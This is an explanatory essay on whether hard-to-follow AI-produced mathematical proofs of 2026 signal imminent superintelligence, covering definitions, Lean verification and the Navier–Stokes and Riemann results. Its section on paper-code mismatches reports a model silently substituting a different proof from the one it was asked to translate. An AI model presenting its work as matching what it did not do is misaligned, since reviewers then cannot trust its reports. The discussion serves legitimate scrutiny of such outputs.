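# Does AI research that humans cannot follow mean superintelligence is close?

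## The inference and its terms

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Mathematicians accepted the proof as correct because a computer program had checked it, but they struggled to learn anything from it. Some people conclude from results like this that AI has passed the top of the human range, and that reaching superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, now needs only more computing power. Others think superintelligence is still far off, or doubt that there is a single distance to measure.

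Written out in steps, the reasoning behind the large conclusion goes like this:

1. AI systems produce correct research that people cannot follow. (*Observation*, although "cannot follow" has more than one meaning.)
2. So AI has passed the best humans in at least that kind of work. (*Assumption*: that whatever produces a result is abler than the people who fail to follow it.)
3. AI got this far without any new kind of ability, by means of more training, more copies and more running time. (*Assumption*, with some observation behind it.)
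4. So only computational barriers remain: limits of speed, memory, copies or running time, which more resources would remove. (*Assumption*.)
5. Computation is growing fast. (*Observation*: Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, put the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, at about tenfold a year.)
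6. So the gap between present systems and superintelligence is small. (*Conclusion*.)

The inference depends mostly on the claims that no new ability was needed and that only computation is missing. The first is hard for outsiders to check because the agents ran on a new internal model, and OpenAI did not explain how it had trained that model. OpenAI did report that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (the small units in which a language model writes), which seems to point to scale as the explanation. The second claim generalises from past progress to future progress and from mathematics to everything else. Even if both claims are true, fast growth in computation does not show that the gap is small unless we also know how much ability a given increase in computation produces.

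No single author seems to have stated the whole inference, which is reconstructed here from people who each hold part of it. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, comes closest. According to the Business Today article *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*, he took an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a sign that the hardest problems in nearly every field are now easier than what AI has already done. But the hurdles he sees remaining are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and experiments take more than computation. He also called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable.

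Other writers make parts of the argument. Alberto's *Audience at a Magic Show*, an essay on a batch of more than 300 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, argues that people will fail to keep up with AI in mathematics, as they did in chess. This covers the first two steps. *why do people think humans are stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes what AI could gain over people as "a massive quantitative gap", which is close to the idea that only computation is missing. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, predicts that hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This is also an argument that superintelligence is close, but it starts from AI that can automate AI research and doesn't depend on unreadable proofs. Specialists often start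 there too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Nearly all were willing to discuss runaway progress as the natural result of automating AI research, though they disagreed about when it would happen and how fast. So an objection to the six steps may not affect the more common argument that superintelligence is close.

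### AGI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), means a system about as able as the median human across most cognitive tasks, which is how Genewein and colleagues use the term. Such a system need not be able to do research mathematics, since the median human cannot, but it has to manage most cognitive tasks. Present models already beat people at many things without being general enough to count as AGI, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects. A system could therefore prove theorems that no person could and still fall short of AGI.

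The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His definition does not specify which humans to use for the comparison. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, had earlier defined an "ultraintelligent machine" by comparison with any single person, "however clever".

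Genewein and colleagues set a much stricter test: a superintelligence must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A superintelligence should do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because a group with newer technology might build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

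Whether there is any gap at all can depend on which definition is used. A system that far outperforms every individual person in virtually all domains, with each running copy doing the work of ten experts, is already a superintelligence on Bostrom's definition. On the stricter one, if the rival group has 20,000 experts, the system would have to match their ten years of work, or 200,000 expert-years, within one year. That would take 20,000 copies working together without losing efficiency. If the work divides well, the system lacks only the hardware to run them, but otherwise it may lack something that hardware cannot supply.

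Hector Zenil of King's College London, interviewed in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), sets an even stricter test, requiring a superintelligence to be "superhuman and flawless". He adds that no clear boundary separates it from AGI. If superintelligence must be flawless, AI might never reach it.

Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom estimates that at 10,000 times human speed it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so well that the whole far outperforms any existing mind or group, and it is strongest on problems that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are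 smarter than chimpanzees. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so the differences between them might not matter much in the long run, though they matter a good deal for what each could do directly.

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) also matter for the claim that only computational barriers remain. Genewein and colleagues list the advantages of digital minds that grow with computation: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move between machines, exact copying, and direct sharing of what each copy has learned. Faster processing gives the speed form. Copying with shared learning gives the collective form, of which 10,000 cooperating agents are an early and narrow example. Nothing on the list clearly gives the quality form, though larger working memory comes closest.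 The six steps rest on an assumption about whether enough memory and time add up to a better mind, or whether some minds have abilities that others could not gain with any amount of either.

### What "the gap" measures

The gap can be in ability, computation, or years, and it can be wide on one measure and narrow on another. Suppose a system matches the best human expert in every field and misses the stricter definition only because its owner cannot run enough copies, which would take a thousand times the present effective compute. The gap in computation is wide, but it would close in three years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and there is hardly any gap in the ability of each copy.

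Suppose instead that a system's one shortfall is that it cannot learn from a month in a job as a new employee would. This might look slight on a test of ability, and the fix, once found, might need little computation. Overcoming the shortfall could still take decades if nobody thinks of the fix.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala made part of this separation years before the current results. He asked how much more capable than people AI could become, and separately how easily it could get there. He found no meaningful lower limit on the time required, and thought that AI systems might become major actors within days or weeks. This means that short times can't be ruled out, but it gives no reason to expect them over long ones.

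### Checked and understood

Verification establishes that a result is correct, and a person or a program can do it. A person comprehends a result when they understand why it holds and can explain it and use its ideas elsewhere. Mathematicians have long wanted both from a proof. The geometer William Thurston, whom Collas (2026) quotes in an essay on mathematics and AI, put comprehension first: "What we are producing is human understanding."

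Mathematicians can check a result without understanding it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer work through 1,936 cases, and Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, treat this as one of the first such results. Readers can also think they understand an argument that is wrong. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that AI-written proofs "will always look convincing", right or wrong.

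Confidence in the Navier–Stokes proof rests on Lean, a program that deals with that danger. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that software is correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A person or, now often, an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the proof and accepts it only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and previously accepted theorems, so an argument with a gap fails however persuasive it sounds.

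A successful check shows that the theorem, as written in the code, follows from the axioms, but not that the code expresses the theorem people had in mind. International Business Times explains in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* that experts still have to confirm that the problem was stated correctly and that the proof uses no hidden assumptions. Zvi Mowshowitz gave the same caution in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* about an earlier set of AI results that came with Lean proofs. The checker can also be faulty. Yu and Jia recall a bug in Coq, a similar program, that for a time let false theorems through.

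Mathematicians can reduce both doubts. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the Riemann proof in November 2026, people from the Lean community ran it through several independent checkers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. The reviewers also confirmed that the theorem in the code matched the original hypothesis. Checks like these make "correct" in the first step of the inference about as certain as it gets in mathematics.

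A Lean check does not give people an understanding of a proof, because it does not show which ideas the proof depends on or where else they might work. Checked results can also now accumulate faster than people can study them. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would need 132,800 hours of work to turn OpenAI's 166 pages into Lean, while the AI took 17 hours. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because it sets hours of human labour against elapsed hours for a system that may do many things at once, but the AI was still clearly faster.

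### Three ways of not following

In its mildest sense, "people cannot follow it" means that nobody has read it yet. Alpöge's proof came as about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files, and it was certified within a day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, he admits he does not yet understand all of its arguments, and researchers are working on shorter explanations.

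The length of the code is less informative than it seems, because formal proofs are much longer than the arguments they encode. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. A reader of Computational Complexity reported factors of around 1,000 for some AI-written proofs about computation, made with a different checker. At that ratio, 17 million lines would shrink to about 17,000, the length of a long book. At a ratio of ten, they would shrink to 1.7 million, which no one person is likely to read. We can't determine which estimate is closer from the size of the file alone, so we won't know until somebody extracts the argument.

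A result can also be short enough to read and still be very hard to follow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that OpenAI's manuscript "is not written for humans", though he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Earlier in the summer, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had a Lean-checked proof about a simpler set of fluid equations, but its AI-written explanation was barely readable. According to Scientific American, they began working through it step by step to put it in a form that colleagues could digest. The obstacle in these cases is at least partly the writing, and a brilliant person who writes badly poses the same problem.

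In the strongest sense of "cannot follow", no explanation would be enough, however good the writer and however patient the reader. Yu and Jia allow for this when they suggest that mathematics may divide into a part that humans can understand and a part that they cannot. They cite theorems in logic showing that some proofs cannot be made substantially shorter within a given formal system, and they call it plausible that AI systems already produce such proofs, though they identify none. However, a system with stronger axioms can sometimes allow a far shorter proof of the same statement. A further claim is that people could lose even the ability to check. *beyond our bandwidth an observer class view of asi*, another LessWrong essay, describes hypothetical devices that a superintelligence keeps running reliably, although no certificate of their safety is small enough for humans to examine. Anyone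 with a computer and enough patience can still check the proofs of 2026 by running the checkers again.

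## AI research of 2026 that people struggled to follow

### A proof that mathematicians could read

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, AI's run of famous mathematical results began on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat sheet. Erdős knew that a square grid gives somewhat more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model found arrangements, with as many points as you like, that exceed this bound for one particular ε.

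Nine mathematicians analysed the proof and published a shorter one in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The complete argument takes about four pages. The grid gives many pairs of points at distance one because some whole numbers are a sum of two squares in many ways. Many grid points therefore lie at the same distance from any given one, and the grid can be shrunk until that distance is one. The model replaced the grid with points from larger number systems and let their dimension grow without limit. The number of elements of length one then grows exponentially with the dimension, fast enough to outweigh the factors that reduce the count. Projecting the points back onto the plane preserves these unit distances. The exponent in the explicit version is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

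Alon and colleagues could also tell which parts were new. Most of the ingredients had been in the literature for years, and a novel step was to let the dimension grow. After reading the proof, Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime number was enough where the model had used several, and the group concluded that the model's version had been needlessly subtle. The proof was readable partly because people had improved the model's first write-up with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Mathematicians had soon checked, explained and simplified this result, but they have managed much less with most of the larger results that followed.

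### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, has offered $1 million since 2000. It asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the official statement offers four routes to the prize, two by proving that smooth flows last forever and two by showing that they can break down. The breakdown routes allow an outside force, such as stirring, to act on the fluid. OpenAI's agents used such a force to show that a fluid starting at rest can blow up.

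Being able to choose the force makes the problem easier in one respect, because a mathematician can write down a flow that blows up and then calculate the force the equations need to produce it. But that force has to stay smooth right up to the blowup, and usually it doesn't. Most experts write the equations without a force because they had assumed it would make no difference. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* therefore predicted that some would see OpenAI's result as solving the problem through a loophole, and added that it wasn't clear whether the proof could be extended to the case without a force. OpenAI did not intend to claim the prize. The Clay Institute announced on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would take its time over the review. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two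 years and to have won general acceptance.

The 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens over the weekend, which NPR estimated would cost $6–10 million at the price of OpenAI's best public model. It put the cost of the company's whole attempt on several famous problems at $15–20 million. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese report that draws on Scientific American, says that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated that collaboration among many agents may account for less than a tenth of the success. He gave more weight to the underlying model's ability, and to its capacity to work for a long time and explore several solutions in parallel. OpenAI has not run the comparison that would settle this, because controlled experiments with thousands of agents cost too much. If Brown is right, the large number of agents is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that scale alone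 produced the proof.

Few people doubt the theorem, because Lean accepted 616,000 lines of code that prove it, but the 166-page paper is hard to follow. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR two weeks after the announcement that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano complained that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, or explain how an idea in one place feeds into others. Shortly after the announcement, Gamburd (2026) noted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that nobody had yet publicly claimed to have read the paper in full, although he presumed that people could.

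### The dispute over credit

How much of the approach the AI found by itself matters for the inference. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been building blowups with the help of a force for several years. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge took up their approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement, working with several AI models. By 15 August they had a forced blowup for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. They posted it just before midnight on 7 September, hours before the announcement.

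People could explain this proof. Tao (2026) recounted that Buckmaster had told him some of the key ideas over the phone. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build a solution in stages, each time adding a small, rapidly varying correction to the existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction exponentially, so that it takes over at the right moment for the next stage to begin. Earlier versions of the method needed a rough force, but Alpöge and Buckmaster used a smooth one. Their written version was poor (Buckmaster told NPR that everything had been "rushed out"), but they knew what the ideas were.

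Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned which approach he and Alpöge were using and then had its model pursue it. He also says the company offered him authorship of a Navier–Stokes paper if he left out Alpöge, who works for its rival Anthropic. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and responded by trying its model on all the open ones. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept drafts in Codex, but OpenAI says an internal investigation, which outsiders cannot check, found that Buckmaster's prompts there could not have influenced the result, even through training.

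Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a statement on 11 September criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Ten days later OpenAI set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help review and publicise its results, but said the group would not advise on how fast the company pursued them.

By October the experts who had worked on the paper had changed their view of who deserved credit. According to IT之家, several groups told Scientific American that OpenAI's proof increasingly appeared not to follow the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Gonzalo Cao-Labora, one of the mathematicians, thought the similarities might be superficial and that OpenAI might have published before understanding its own proof. If so, there is much less reason to suspect that the agents copied Buckmaster and Alpöge. The rumour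 could still have helped, since it is useful to know that a problem is close to being solved. Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved.

### The paper and the code do not match

On 6 October three mathematicians reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) that OpenAI's Lean code and its paper contain different arguments. They start with a small example of how this can happen. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship public model, a wrong proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model wrote a correct proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took the Lean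 check as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

In the Navier–Stokes paper they found two clear mismatches:

- One lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation. The paper's bound uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, and the closest bound in the Lean code uses m + 5. The two proofs add up different series, and the Lean bound is strictly weaker.
- Another estimate limits the effect of the fluid's pressure near the edge of a large region. The Lean version contains an extra quantity and the code reaches it by a substantively different argument. Neither bound can easily be compared with the other.

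Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. The extra derivative looks fairly harmless, since the code proves the final theorem using the weaker bound. The pressure estimate seems more serious, because no machine has checked the written argument for it. They recommend that mathematicians referee AI-written papers as they would any others, even if a Lean proof of the same theorem exists. They also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose well enough to translate it faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve, so better software alone wouldn't guarantee that the prose and the code match.

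OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, which took the team two weeks of detailed checking to find, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company explains that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Anders Hansen himself thinks the code does solve the problem. Even so, a mathematician who mastered all 166 pages might understand a different proof from the one that Lean checked.

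### OpenAI's October releases

Also on 6 October, OpenAI published several hundred more results. Counts range from more than 300 to 706, the figure Understanding AI gives. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) reports that the results included work on four Millennium problems: Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. He is a mathematician who doubts that AI will make his profession obsolete, but he accepts that many of the results are correct. OpenAI posted the files on the code-sharing site GitHub in a fairly loose form, and mathematicians expected to need years to digest them.

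There are so many results that people cannot follow them, mostly because nobody has had the time. The volume also makes mistakes in the statements harder to catch. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* (2026) mentions that experts had found faults in some of the Lean proofs OpenAI has published, where the code does not quite state the intended problem or relies on a non-standard assumption.

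On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results on famous problems. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space an infinitely thin needle can sweep out while turning to point in every direction. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI's claimed proof covers any number. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long any algorithm must take to solve a standard problem in logic. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to derive limits on many other tasks. OpenAI released both outputs so that experts could start studying them.

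OpenAI withheld the third result, which concerns the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks for a proof that a theory underlying particle physics exists as a rigorous mathematical object, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part, but gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. Many mathematicians criticised this sort of secrecy at a meeting at the Royal Society on 29 October.

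By 12 November the committee had released the Lean code, a validation and an assessment, but not the 1,147 pages. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, accepts that the code proves something but argues that OpenAI established only "weak" existence. Roughly, this means taking a sequence of approximations to the theory and showing that some of them approach a limit, without showing that the limit has the properties physicists want. The official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes such a proof unless it also establishes further properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. For that reason, the post calls OpenAI's claim to have proved part of the prize problem "extremely misleading". Its author is plainly hostile to the whole enterprise, but the point about the official terms doesn't depend on that. Nobody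 seems to have shown that the theorem is false, but it is in doubt whether it proves what people thought it did.

The post also reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to work out explanations from it. So withholding the text no longer keeps people from the argument for long, and AI may do much of the explaining as well as the proving.

### The claims of 20 November

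In July, Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about polynomials. In August he posted a hundred-page proof about six-dimensional spheres, and on 20 November he was involved in three more results. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed the November results in order of how well people understood them.

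People had understood the Euler result best. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy help from AI, proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. They wrote a paper that people can read and formalised the proof in Lean.

In a 79-page paper, Alpöge and Buckmaster make the same claim for the Navier–Stokes equations, which would remove the supposed loophole in OpenAI's result. Tao called the paper "technically human-readable" and thought the strategy was broadly clear, though the proof still needed a proper write-up. Alpöge and Buckmaster first use a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. This was one of the routes that experts had expected to work. The proof relies on a file of numerical data that has not yet been released, so outsiders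 can't check the whole argument, even though a Lean version accompanies the paper.

People understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis least. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would mean that prime numbers are spread as evenly as they can be. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version for a wider family of functions. He and Claude worked on it for about six weeks. Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude did much of the technical work, and worked out how long a crucial chain of transformations, called theta lifts, had to be. In the four-page note announcing the proof, Alpöge admitted that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". He and Claude also wrote more than 250,000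 pages of explanation, which he has not released.

Press reports conflict on who has checked these two proofs. Around 25 November, Hindustan Times (2026) reported that nobody outside the two teams had confirmed that the code for either proof states the real problem. But the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, had already certified both the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis beforehand, and dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools then confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check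 new results* notes that a bug in one checker is unlikely to occur in another.

The most recent detailed record of the checks is a page by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own four checks finished on 21 November with no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems that rewrites Alpöge's 17 million lines in about 76,000, or in 300,000 for a version meant to be more readable. The compact version passed Rubinstein's checks on 26 November, with six different checkers accepting it. About a week later Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, examined a physics graduate student's much-shared claim to have found a fatal flaw. Singal found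 that everything had held up as far as the experts were concerned, and the checks do not support the student's claim.

The Hindustan Times report seems to be right about the Navier–Stokes paper. No outsider had reported a complete check by late November, and none could do one without the missing file.

Anthropic's team made the code for the Riemann proof more than 200 times shorter in five days, so most of the original length seems to have come from how Claude wrote the proof and not from what the proof needs. Alpöge admitted on 24 November that his code was "full of garbage". The remaining 76,000 lines of Lean are still hard to read, and shortening the code may have made individual lines harder to follow, but a group of specialists could plausibly get through them.

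Explanation has moved more slowly. Rubinstein has drafted a guide to the proof, again with AI help, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright, so it outlines the argument and leaves large parts unexplained. Tao tentatively concluded from early analysis of the code that the proof draws on the full power of modern work in two advanced fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. If so, some people already know this kind of mathematics well, though Alpöge does not.

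Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have published at that stage. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, saying that he had found the right volume in a library of every possible book and had not claimed to have written it in the usual sense. Calegari added that work on the hypothesis could now begin. Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent sure the proof was correct, but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

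There may also be a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo drafted a 900-page proof without AI, that he had shared work towards it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and that the draft became public hours after the announcement. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it holds, a human proved the hypothesis at almost the same time as AI did.

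### Outside mathematics

No equally clear case seems to exist outside mathematics. The Exponential Time Hypothesis matters mostly to computer scientists and Yang–Mills theory to physicists, but in both cases the AI produced a theorem. Game-playing programs come closest. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go and beats everyone, but the mathematician Peter Sarnak, whom Gamburd quotes, says it gives no explanation of its guesses that a person could understand. Its wins show that it plays well, much as a proof checker shows that a proof is correct.

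Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. If an AI system proposed a drug for reasons nobody could follow, people would have to test the drug, which might take years. An unexplained answer in such a field is a guess until it is tested, however good the system that produced it. So the evidence that AI produces correct research people cannot follow comes almost entirely from mathematics, where checking is unusually easy.

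The table gives the latest status of each result, as of the beginning of December 2026 for the Riemann proof and October for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

| Result | Date (2026) | Length | Machine check | Human check | Can anyone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture (OpenAI) | 20 May | About 4 pages in the mathematicians' version | None reported | Nine mathematicians verified and simplified it | Yes |
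| Forced Euler blowup (Alpöge, Buckmaster) | 7 September | Not reported | Lean | Authors reworked the AI's argument | Yes, at least the key ideas |
| Forced Navier–Stokes blowup (OpenAI) | 8 September | 166 pages; 616,000 lines of Lean | Lean accepted the code, which differs from the paper | Partial; no report of a full reading | Not fully |
| Mass release (OpenAI) | 6 October | More than 300 results; one count is 706 | Lean for some | Barely begun | Unknown for most |
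| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October | Not reported | Not reported | Experts had begun by early November | No report of it |
| Yang–Mills existence (OpenAI) | 26 October; code by 12 November | 1,147 pages, withheld | Lean | Committee of five physicists; a critic disputes what the theorem amounts to | Not publicly |
| Unforced Euler blowup (Alpöge, Buckmaster, Coiculescu) | 20 November | Not reported | Lean | Readable paper; no report of a full outside review | Yes |
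| Unforced Navier–Stokes blowup (Alpöge, Buckmaster) | 20 November | 79 pages | Incomplete without the missing data file | None reported from outside the team | Broad strategy only |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, Claude) | 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean; 76,000 after rewriting | Several independent checkers, 21 and 26 November | Experts confirmed the statement; nobody has reported reading the whole proof | Only in part |

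## The view that little now separates AI from superintelligence

Long before any AI had proved a famous theorem, some writers expected, based on reasoning about brains and evolution, that AI would pass quickly through the human range, the span of ability from the least to the most able people. The results of 2026 support a newer argument that today's methods already reach the top of that range in some work, so nothing essential seems to be missing. A few people go further and think superintelligence has already arrived.

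### From the village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute best known for his warnings about advanced AI, made the older argument in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, now on the site Read the Sequences. He describes two diagrams that he often drew in lectures. The first is a horizontal line with "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right, which is how intelligence looks to people who deal only with other people. The second has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two side by side, and the line continues far to the right.

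Yudkowsky puts the village idiot next to Einstein because their brains have nearly the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's advantage may come from a few minor genetic differences, or "engine tweaks". The difference between either of them and a chimpanzee is far larger. Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart by their intelligence.

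The diagram compares how minds are designed, not what they achieve. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Einstein achieved vastly more in physics than the average person. His point is that a tiny change in a mind's design can make an enormous difference to what it achieves. Since AI developers work on the design, one modest improvement might take AI across the whole range of human intelligence.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed with the second diagram when he saw it at a conference in 2006, saying, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." This astonished Yudkowsky, who thought the right-hand side was for things like a computer the size of Jupiter. He admits that he got such ideas from science fiction, which is not evidence. But he also argues that minds could be far more intelligent than Einstein's, because evolution shaped human brains for tasks like hunting and arguing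 over food. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, so a mind designed for research could presumably do much better.

Yudkowsky's essay contains no dates or speeds. Nick Bostrom used a similar diagram in *Superintelligence* to argue that building a machine as clever as the village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it was much cleverer than any human. He therefore expected AI to go straight past the human level, but he did not claim to know when it would reach that level.

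Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explained what this does to a forecast in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. A forecaster might then expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If the human range is as narrow as Yudkowsky thinks, AI could instead match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. (Alexander wrote the post because evidence from chess and other fields seemed to contradict this.)

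At the same pace, the system in Alexander's example would by 3 January be as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the average person. That might count as superintelligence on Bostrom's definition, though perhaps not on the stricter one, and it would still be far from the right-hand end of Yudkowsky's line. On the narrow-range argument, then, superintelligence is close only if it begins fairly close to Einstein's level.

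### The speed of human evolution

The other reason for the older view is how quickly humans evolved. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to those of apes. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only about six or seven million years ago, and since then the brain in the human line has roughly tripled in size while keeping the same main parts. Selection can only keep small random changes that happen to help, so the step from ape to human probably didn't depend on a long series of new inventions. Engineers can plan ahead and copy whatever works, so they might be able to take the next step quickly.

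This argument doesn't depend on the range of human intelligence being narrow. Writing on Slate Star Codex, Alexander considered the possibility that the range is immense, with Einstein as far above the average person as the average person is above a mouse. AI would then take a long time to cross it, but evolution would have produced an enormous gain in a very short time. That suggests intelligence is easy to increase once a mind has a certain amount of general ability. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

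Alexander was not confident in this view. He pointed out that it didn't match the AI of 2017, when people had to work hard for every improvement in a chess program or a self-driving car, and he thought he might be on the wrong track altogether.

### The argument from present systems

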